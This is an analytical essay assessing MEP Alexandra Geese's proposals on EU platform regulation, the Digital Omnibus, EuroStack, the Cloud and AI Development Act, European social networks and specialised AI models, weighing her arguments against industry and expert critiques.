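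Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, reads the decision more favourably, as the first full enforcement of parts of the law, and thinks the EU is afraid to call it a win. The Commission also had reason to begin with these breaches, because anyone can check whether an advertising archive works, whereas showing that a ranking system endangers elections takes internal data and evidence about voters. Researchers who gain access to X's data could help supply both. Still, the Commission opened its proceedings in December 2023 and took almost two years to rule on these easier breaches.

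The DSA probably doesn't permit the ban she wants. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing a recommendation system. The Commission can fine an individual platform for doing too little, but neither article lets it outlaw a method of ranking for all platforms. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, which suggests that the legislators, Geese among them, expected profiling to continue in the others.

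A decision against a single platform could still give Geese much of what she wants. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and that the company should change its recommendation system and other features. The Commission could try the same approach with risks to elections, but it would have to prove that the risk exists and that a milder measure would not be enough. A platform's lawyers could cite in its defence the American experiment in which chronological feeds left users' political attitudes unchanged. A general ban would probably need a new law. Geese has also looked to national governments, and in February 2026 she praised Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, for a plan that included making algorithmic manipulation a crime.

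### The Digital Omnibus

While she was asking for tougher enforcement, the Commission proposed loosening some of the rules. Two of its proposals matter most for AI. One would make it easier for companies to train models on personal data without asking for consent. The other would delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

The Commission argues that companies, especially smaller ones, need simpler rules and lower costs. It also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. Geese (2025), in *Why this was a good AND bad week for digital sovereignty*, replies that European technology companies complain to her mainly about a lack of investment and of certainty for long-term planning, and much less about data protection. In her view, the package therefore mostly benefits the American and Chinese giants, which could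 extract European data even more easily.

She is probably right about who gains most from the use of personal data for training, because permission to use it is worth more to a company that already has hundreds of millions of users' posts, searches or chats than to a start-up with none. But she also told her readers that the Commission wanted to remove people's option to object, whereas its proposal gives them an unconditional right to object to this use of their data. That right only helps people who know about it and use it. The attached press release is more accurate and says only that companies could use the data without consent, subject to safeguards that may not work.

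The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that companies could share records more freely if they themselves cannot match the user IDs to real people. Geese objects that advertisers do not need a name to target someone. If she is right, the change would supply more data to the same advertising market she wants the Commission to break open.

Her argument that the package favours big tech applies less well to the delay. Extra time may well help a small German software company more than Microsoft, because only Microsoft can afford a large compliance department. The stronger objection to the delay is that people judged by these systems have to wait longer for protection.

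Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI part in May 2026. High-risk rules will apply from December 2027 to systems such as recruitment software and from August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Geese did not prevent the delay. The agreement left open the question of training data, where her case is better, because the changes to data-protection law are in a separate bill.

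### Late products, small firms and tariffs

Critics of EU regulation say that it keeps new technology away from Europeans. In 2024, for example, Apple held back its AI features from iPhones in the EU and blamed the DMA. The features arrived about six months after the American launch. A company in a dispute with its regulator has an interest in making such delays visible, but some of the delay is genuine, since opening a system to competitors takes engineering work.

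Geese blames European investors, not regulation, for holding Europe back. She told the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung that they are the "real reason", because they have long avoided young digital companies, pushing them to move to the United States for capital. That may explain why Europe has few large technology companies of its own, but not why finished American products reach Berlin late.

The burden on small firms depends on the law. The DMA applies only to gatekeepers, and the DSA's rules on systemic risk apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, however, can apply to a start-up that builds one. Geese says that companies should be able to implement the act easily, but she opposes the Omnibus exemptions for small and medium-sized firms because the harm an AI system does "does not depend on size". She is right about the harm,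 but compliance costs weigh more heavily on a firm with ten employees. Without exemptions, small firms would need practical help to offset this burden, and she says little about what kind.

The American government objects that the rules discriminate against American companies. Trump called the Google fine "discriminatory", according to Tamsut (2025), in *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*. His administration has repeatedly threatened tariffs, and The Next Web reports that the administration opened a trade investigation the day after the EU fined Google under its digital rules. Most gatekeepers are American, but the DMA also covers TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, and the Dutch travel site Booking.com. In the advertising case, an American court found Google liable for much of the same conduct.

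Geese calls the threats blackmail and thinks that giving in invites more of them. After the Omnibus came out, she wrote that "bowing down to Trump" would make Europe less independent. Events since then partly support her, because the Commission fined Google again in July 2026 and designated the two clouds in December despite the pressure. It is harder to establish whether the pressure has kept the fines low or slowed the advertising case. Whelan says the case is difficult regardless of relations with Washington, which is plausible given the global design of Google's system. European carmakers and other exporters would bear the cost of tariffs imposed over a dispute about search results, and Geese doesn't say how much of that cost she would accept.

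## What does she want Europe to build instead, and could it work?

Geese also wants Europe to build its own chips, cloud services and AI models, because breaking up or regulating American companies would not provide them. Her plan is EuroStack, which she launched with the competition economist Cristina Caffarra. It is a policy proposal and a campaign, not a company or an EU programme with a budget.

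### From chips to AI

In her Tech Policy Press essay, Geese lists ten parts of the stack: hardware, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud, software, platforms, algorithms, data and AI. Europe's starting position is very different in each. It makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it doesn't make those chips. Raconteur (2025) points to a €10 billion plant in Germany, a joint venture of TSMC, Infineon, NXP and Bosch, but the plant will mainly supply carmakers and other industry, with technology several generations too old for the best AI chips.

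Europe is stronger in telecom networks, where Ericsson and Nokia are among the world's largest equipment makers. In cloud and software it has much smaller competitors, such as Nextcloud, whose open-source office tools the French interior ministry uses, and the French cloud provider OVHcloud. Geese sees the data that Europe's factories produce as its best asset. Europe has almost no social networks of any size.

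Europe therefore can't have a fully European stack for years, since even OVHcloud relies on foreign chips in its data centres. Geese doesn't demand one. She told the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung that she wants European alternatives in "as many of these areas as possible", but doesn't want "digital silos". She would first analyse Europe's strengths and weaknesses, then invest where it already has an advantage or can close an important gap. This is sensible, but it leaves open which gaps Europe should accept.

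### Public demand first

Geese's plan starts with a "Buy-European" clause in EU procurement law that would give European suppliers priority for public digital contracts. These contracts are meant to help the suppliers grow. If a German state signed a ten-year contract with a European provider for email and storage, the provider could borrow against that income to build a data centre, and investors would have a reason to back it instead of an American competitor. With more capacity, it could also sell to private companies.

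A capital markets union would bring in more money by making it easier to invest across borders, so that a Dutch pension fund could back a French start-up as readily as a Dutch one. Geese would also introduce a European digital tax if the United States does not ratify the OECD agreement on taxing multinationals, and she suggests spending the revenue on EuroStack.

A capital markets union and a digital tax are both slow or uncertain. EU governments have been working towards the union since 2015. A digital tax needs the consent of every member state, and the Commission's 2018 proposal for a 3 percent tax failed because it didn't get it. The Commission had expected the tax to raise about €5 billion a year. Digital revenues have grown since, but Trump has threatened extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes, as Burwell and Propp (2026) report in *Digital sovereignty*, a study for the Atlantic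 Council.

The procurement preference has advanced further, though not for the products Geese cares about most. In March 2026 the Commission presented the Industrial Accelerator Act, which sets minimum quotas for European components. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The path to digital autonomy*, these quotas cover construction, electric vehicles and some climate technologies, but not semiconductors or AI. The EU's general procurement directives, which Geese wanted revised in 2026, still apply. Her hopes for digital contracts therefore rest mainly on the Cloud and AI Development Act.

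### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. According to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, level 1 requires infrastructure in the EU, and level 2 requires proof of independence from non-EU countries. Level 3 adds criteria for European ownership, control and staff. Level 4, for the most critical uses such as defence, requires control of the whole supply chain.

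Every public body would have to buy at least level 1. Member states would assess which public activities matter for public order, and those would need level 2, 3 or 4. Public buyers would also have to weigh "Union added value" alongside price, as Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains. They might ask whether a provider's software comes from European designers or EU-funded research.

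Geese had made three demands before the proposal came out. The first was a broad list of data, such as medical records and defence information, that European companies must keep in the EU. The proposal contains no such list and mostly leaves the decision to member states, so the same kind of hospital record could get stricter protection in France than in Germany. Its duties also fall on public bodies, while private companies in critical sectors may carry out similar assessments if they wish.

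Her second demand was a clear preference for European cloud providers. The added-value criterion gives them an advantage, but a cheaper or better American offer can still win.

The proposal falls furthest short on her third demand, a ban on sovereignty-washing, her term for selling US-controlled services under a European label. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, Irion (2026) finds that level 2 still leaves room for "sovereign clouds" involving American hyperscalers. About 70 percent of public-sector activities would need only level 1, which an American company with a data centre in Frankfurt could probably meet. Level 3 generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could make an exception for providers from countries it recognises. Irion concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to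 change it.

American companies say the same proposal would close the market to them. Peters (2026) presents this view in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* for CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. The association argues that non-EU companies cannot meet the higher levels however secure their services are, and that each of the 27 member governments will draw the line in a different place. The first point is fair for levels 3 and 4, and the second is a problem even for European providers, which also want to sell in every member state. But Irion's reading is closer to the text for most public contracts, because the higher levels would not apply to them.

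The act was not yet law in late November 2026, but Parliament had a draft report. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the telecoms industry welcomed the draft's direction but worried about extending mandatory requirements to private operators of critical services. Such an extension would bring the act closer to what Geese asked for, but it would also make the act much more expensive for banks and energy companies that now run on American clouds.

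### European social networks

Geese wants European social networks as well as stricter rules for the existing ones. The new networks would let users choose between ranking systems and would carry no surveillance-based advertising. They would earn money once newspapers and broadcasters moved their content there and advertisers followed.

In January 2026, after a wave of sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, she and Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a liberal MEP, initiated a letter asking the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, to "build European social media now". Only 54 of the 720 MEPs signed, according to Greens/EFA's *Grok/AI*, but they ranged from the centre-right European People's Party to The Left. The signatories asked the Commission to invest in private European initiatives, support European-owned platforms, and guarantee users the right to take their posts and connections with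 them when they leave a network.

The project she mentions most is Eurosky, which launched in November 2025. It began with building blocks for other developers, not a finished rival to X or Instagram. Eurosky uses the open protocol behind Bluesky, an American network, which separates a user's account from the app that displays it. Users can therefore move their accounts to a European server and still follow the same people. This avoids the usual problem with new networks, which is that people don't join because few others are there. But Bluesky runs much of the shared infrastructure, so Eurosky still depends on an American company.

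Geese wrote before the launch that Eurosky was "already attracting huge interest", but that interest may not turn into users. Mastodon is a discouraging precedent. It started in Germany in 2016 and has no advertising or engagement-based ranking, yet it had fewer than a million monthly active users in 2025. Mastodon was never easy to join and had little money for marketing, so a better-funded network might do better. But Geese's business model depends on media companies moving first, and they have little reason to leave the platforms where their readers are.

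### Smaller models for particular jobs

Geese wants Europe to develop smaller language models instead of chasing American companies in general-purpose ones. The smaller models would use less energy and each serve one field, such as health care, climate or a particular industry. She also wants open-source technology and a public network of supercomputers and "gigafactories", the Commission's name for very large AI data centres. She told the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung that such a network could be "an excellent starting point".

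The Commission has moved closer to her position. According to *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the Commission now emphasises industrial uses of AI instead of developing its own high-performance models. However, the Cloud and AI Development Act keeps open the option of developing such models by setting aside public computing resources for "frontier AI priority projects".

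Two findings from late 2026 make smaller builders' prospects look better than they did when Geese set out this strategy. In September, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Answering a PhD-level science question at 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress, and that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips of the 2023 generation could perform 10^26 operations in roughly a month.

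So Europe could afford the computation for a single strong model. Finding the right method would be harder, because the leading companies keep many of their best algorithms secret and test new ones in many experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October, while the EU set out to raise €20 billion for its gigafactories.

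Falling costs may even weaken the case for small models. A hospital has less reason to commission its own model if a much more capable general one costs a fraction of a cent per question. In 2023 Microsoft researchers showed that better prompting alone was enough for GPT-4, a general model, to beat Google's specially trained medical model on exam questions, by 90.2 percent to 86.5.

Specialisation works better when the important data isn't text. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments fund jointly, has run its own AI forecasting model since February 2025. It beats the centre's conventional model on many measures and uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast. A factory's sensor readings are more like weather data than medical textbooks, so Geese's strategy looks stronger for industry and climate than for a health-care chatbot. For language,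 a European company would usually do better to adapt a large open-weight model, at present probably a Chinese one, than to train a small model from scratch.

The strategy also fits poorly with her argument about coercion. When Washington blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, Europeans lost general-purpose systems that no specialised model could replace. If such systems become essential to research or defence, Europe will need one of its own or a reliable partner that has one.

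### What would it cost?

The best-known cost estimate from supporters is €300 billion over ten years. It comes from a 2025 study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The foundation had an interest in the answer because it is the main shareholder in Bertelsmann, a media company that competes with American platforms for advertising. The Chamber of Progress, an American lobby group, put the cost at more than €5 trillion. It also had an interest in the answer, since its funders include Amazon and Google.

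The figures differ so much mainly because they cover different things. The lower one covers investment in selected European technologies, while the higher one covers replacing almost all American technology. Spread over a decade, the lower figure comes to less than 0.2 percent of the EU's annual economic output and the higher one to nearly 3 percent. Geese's programme is closer to the first, since she wants to build on existing strengths and share the work with partner countries. But €300 billion would not make Europe fully independent of American technology.

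She gives no total in her essay, but she argues that dependence is expensive too, because it sends billions in taxpayers' money to American companies that pay little tax in Europe. There is some support for this in the northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which has moved most of its administration from Microsoft's office software to open-source programs. It expected to save about €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million. But Munich's city government spent years moving to Linux, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows.

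Moving an entire cloud system costs more than replacing a word processor. In *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked officials to show migration costs clearly because they affect the total so much. The board had rejected an earlier version of the assessment before letting the proposal go ahead.

### Weaker products and a divided Europe

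Even if Europe can pay for its own technology, buyers may get something worse. Latvia's economy minister, Viktors Valainis, says most European companies are not at the level of their American counterparts, and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung adds that some European products are also more vulnerable to security breaches. Security may be the more serious problem. A hyperscaler can spread the cost of a large security team over millions of customers, and a hospital that leaves it to avoid a hypothetical American order may become an easier target for Russian hackers. Lithuania's economy minister says American cybersecurity helps protect his country from Russia.

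Geese replies that European companies are behind because they lack investment and long-term customers, and that public contracts would give them both. When people ask her whether it is too late, she answers, "Well, it's always too late. But let's start now." Her argument for public contracts is plausible for storage and office software, where the technology is mature, but a preference for European suppliers can protect one that has stopped improving. The argument would be more convincing if European bidders had to meet the same security standard as everyone else before any preference applied.

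Governments disagree about how far to go. France wants a strong European preference, which would help companies such as OVHcloud and Mistral. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, are more cautious, partly because a quarrel over technology could endanger American support for NATO and Ukraine. Germany and others have proposed "Made with Europe", which would include countries such as Canada, Britain and Norway.

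After a Franco-German summit on the subject in November 2025, Geese praised Macron and wrote that Merz "lacks the courage" to use public money to build up European industry. More courage from Merz wouldn't resolve the point about NATO, since Lithuania would bear more of that risk than Germany. Geese also told her readers that the summit's joint declaration had not been adopted, but Burwell and Propp quote from a final declaration. It commits member states to strengthening digital sovereignty "in an open manner", which France and Germany can each interpret as they like.

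### Can an American cloud be safe enough?

American companies argue that Europe can get most of the protection it wants without changing suppliers. Customers can store data in Europe and encrypt it with keys that only they hold, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. Amazon has set up a separate European cloud with its own staff and management in the EU. The German armed forces' IT provider went further and bought a Google system that runs in the military's own data centres with no connection to Google. CCIA Europe therefore wants the law to set technical security criteria that anyone can verify, wherever a company has its headquarters.

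Geese calls such arrangements "complex legal tricks that depend on foreign-controlled technology". Under the US CLOUD Act, American companies must hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, even if the data is stored in Europe. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee French data would never go to the American authorities. Encryption helps protect stored files, but a cloud service usually has to decrypt data to run an AI model on it.

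The disconnected Google system is a much better safeguard than a European label on an ordinary cloud, because nobody in America can read its data or switch it off remotely. It would still depend on Google for updates, and without security updates it would become dangerous within months. That risk is probably acceptable for a town's parking permits, but Geese has the better argument for defence or hospital records. This difference supports the act's graduated levels more than it supports a general preference for European providers.

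### Concentration and foreign control

Her two main remedies, breaking up dominant companies and switching to European suppliers, solve different problems. If the Commission made Google sell its advertising exchange to another American company, the market would be less concentrated but still under American law. Moving every ministry in Europe from Microsoft to the same European supplier would end Washington's hold over them, but they would still depend on one company.

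European companies can misuse a strong position too. Connect Europe (2026), which represents the continent's large telecoms operators, warns in its position paper on the act that a few large actors could crowd out smaller ones in the planned data-centre zones. It also asks for a European cloud ecosystem "led by" telecoms companies, that is, its own members. European courts and competition authorities could at least control such companies more easily than American ones, but a European government could also pressure them. Geese should take that danger seriously, because she warns about Viktor Orbán's methods of controlling the media.

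Her first answer is open standards, meaning shared formats and interfaces that let customers move their data and programs to another provider. At a conference in Munich she described her aim as "Not closing Europe off, but working with open standards". Standards reduce the power of any supplier, European or American. Switching still costs money, since staff need retraining and programs often rely on one provider's special features. Irion therefore wants public bodies to use several suppliers by default and to choose open source first, while the Commission's proposal only encourages both. Irion's two changes would do more to reconcile Geese's aims than simply preferring European suppliers, because they would reduce dependence on Microsoft without creating a European replacement for it.

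In her essay, Geese adds that European companies would form the core of EuroStack at first, and that it would later open to others, with fair competition guaranteed. She doesn't say when that would happen. Companies that benefit from a preference will lobby to keep it, so an end date or a limit on how much public business one supplier can win would make the promise more credible.

Her third answer is to share the work with other democracies. Green digital experts have proposed a "D-20", an alliance of free digital nations. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung is sympathetic but asks who would lead it and who would pay. The act includes a modest version of this idea by allowing the Commission to recognise other countries, whose providers may then qualify for level 3. CCIA Europe says that no major technology-producing country meets the conditions, while Irion worries that the Commission could face geopolitical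 pressure when it decides which countries to recognise. If the conditions stay as strict as CCIA Europe claims, Canadian and South Korean providers will not qualify for level 3, even if their countries are called partners. But if the Commission relaxes the conditions enough to admit the United States, level 3 will no longer protect Europe from the government Geese worries about most.
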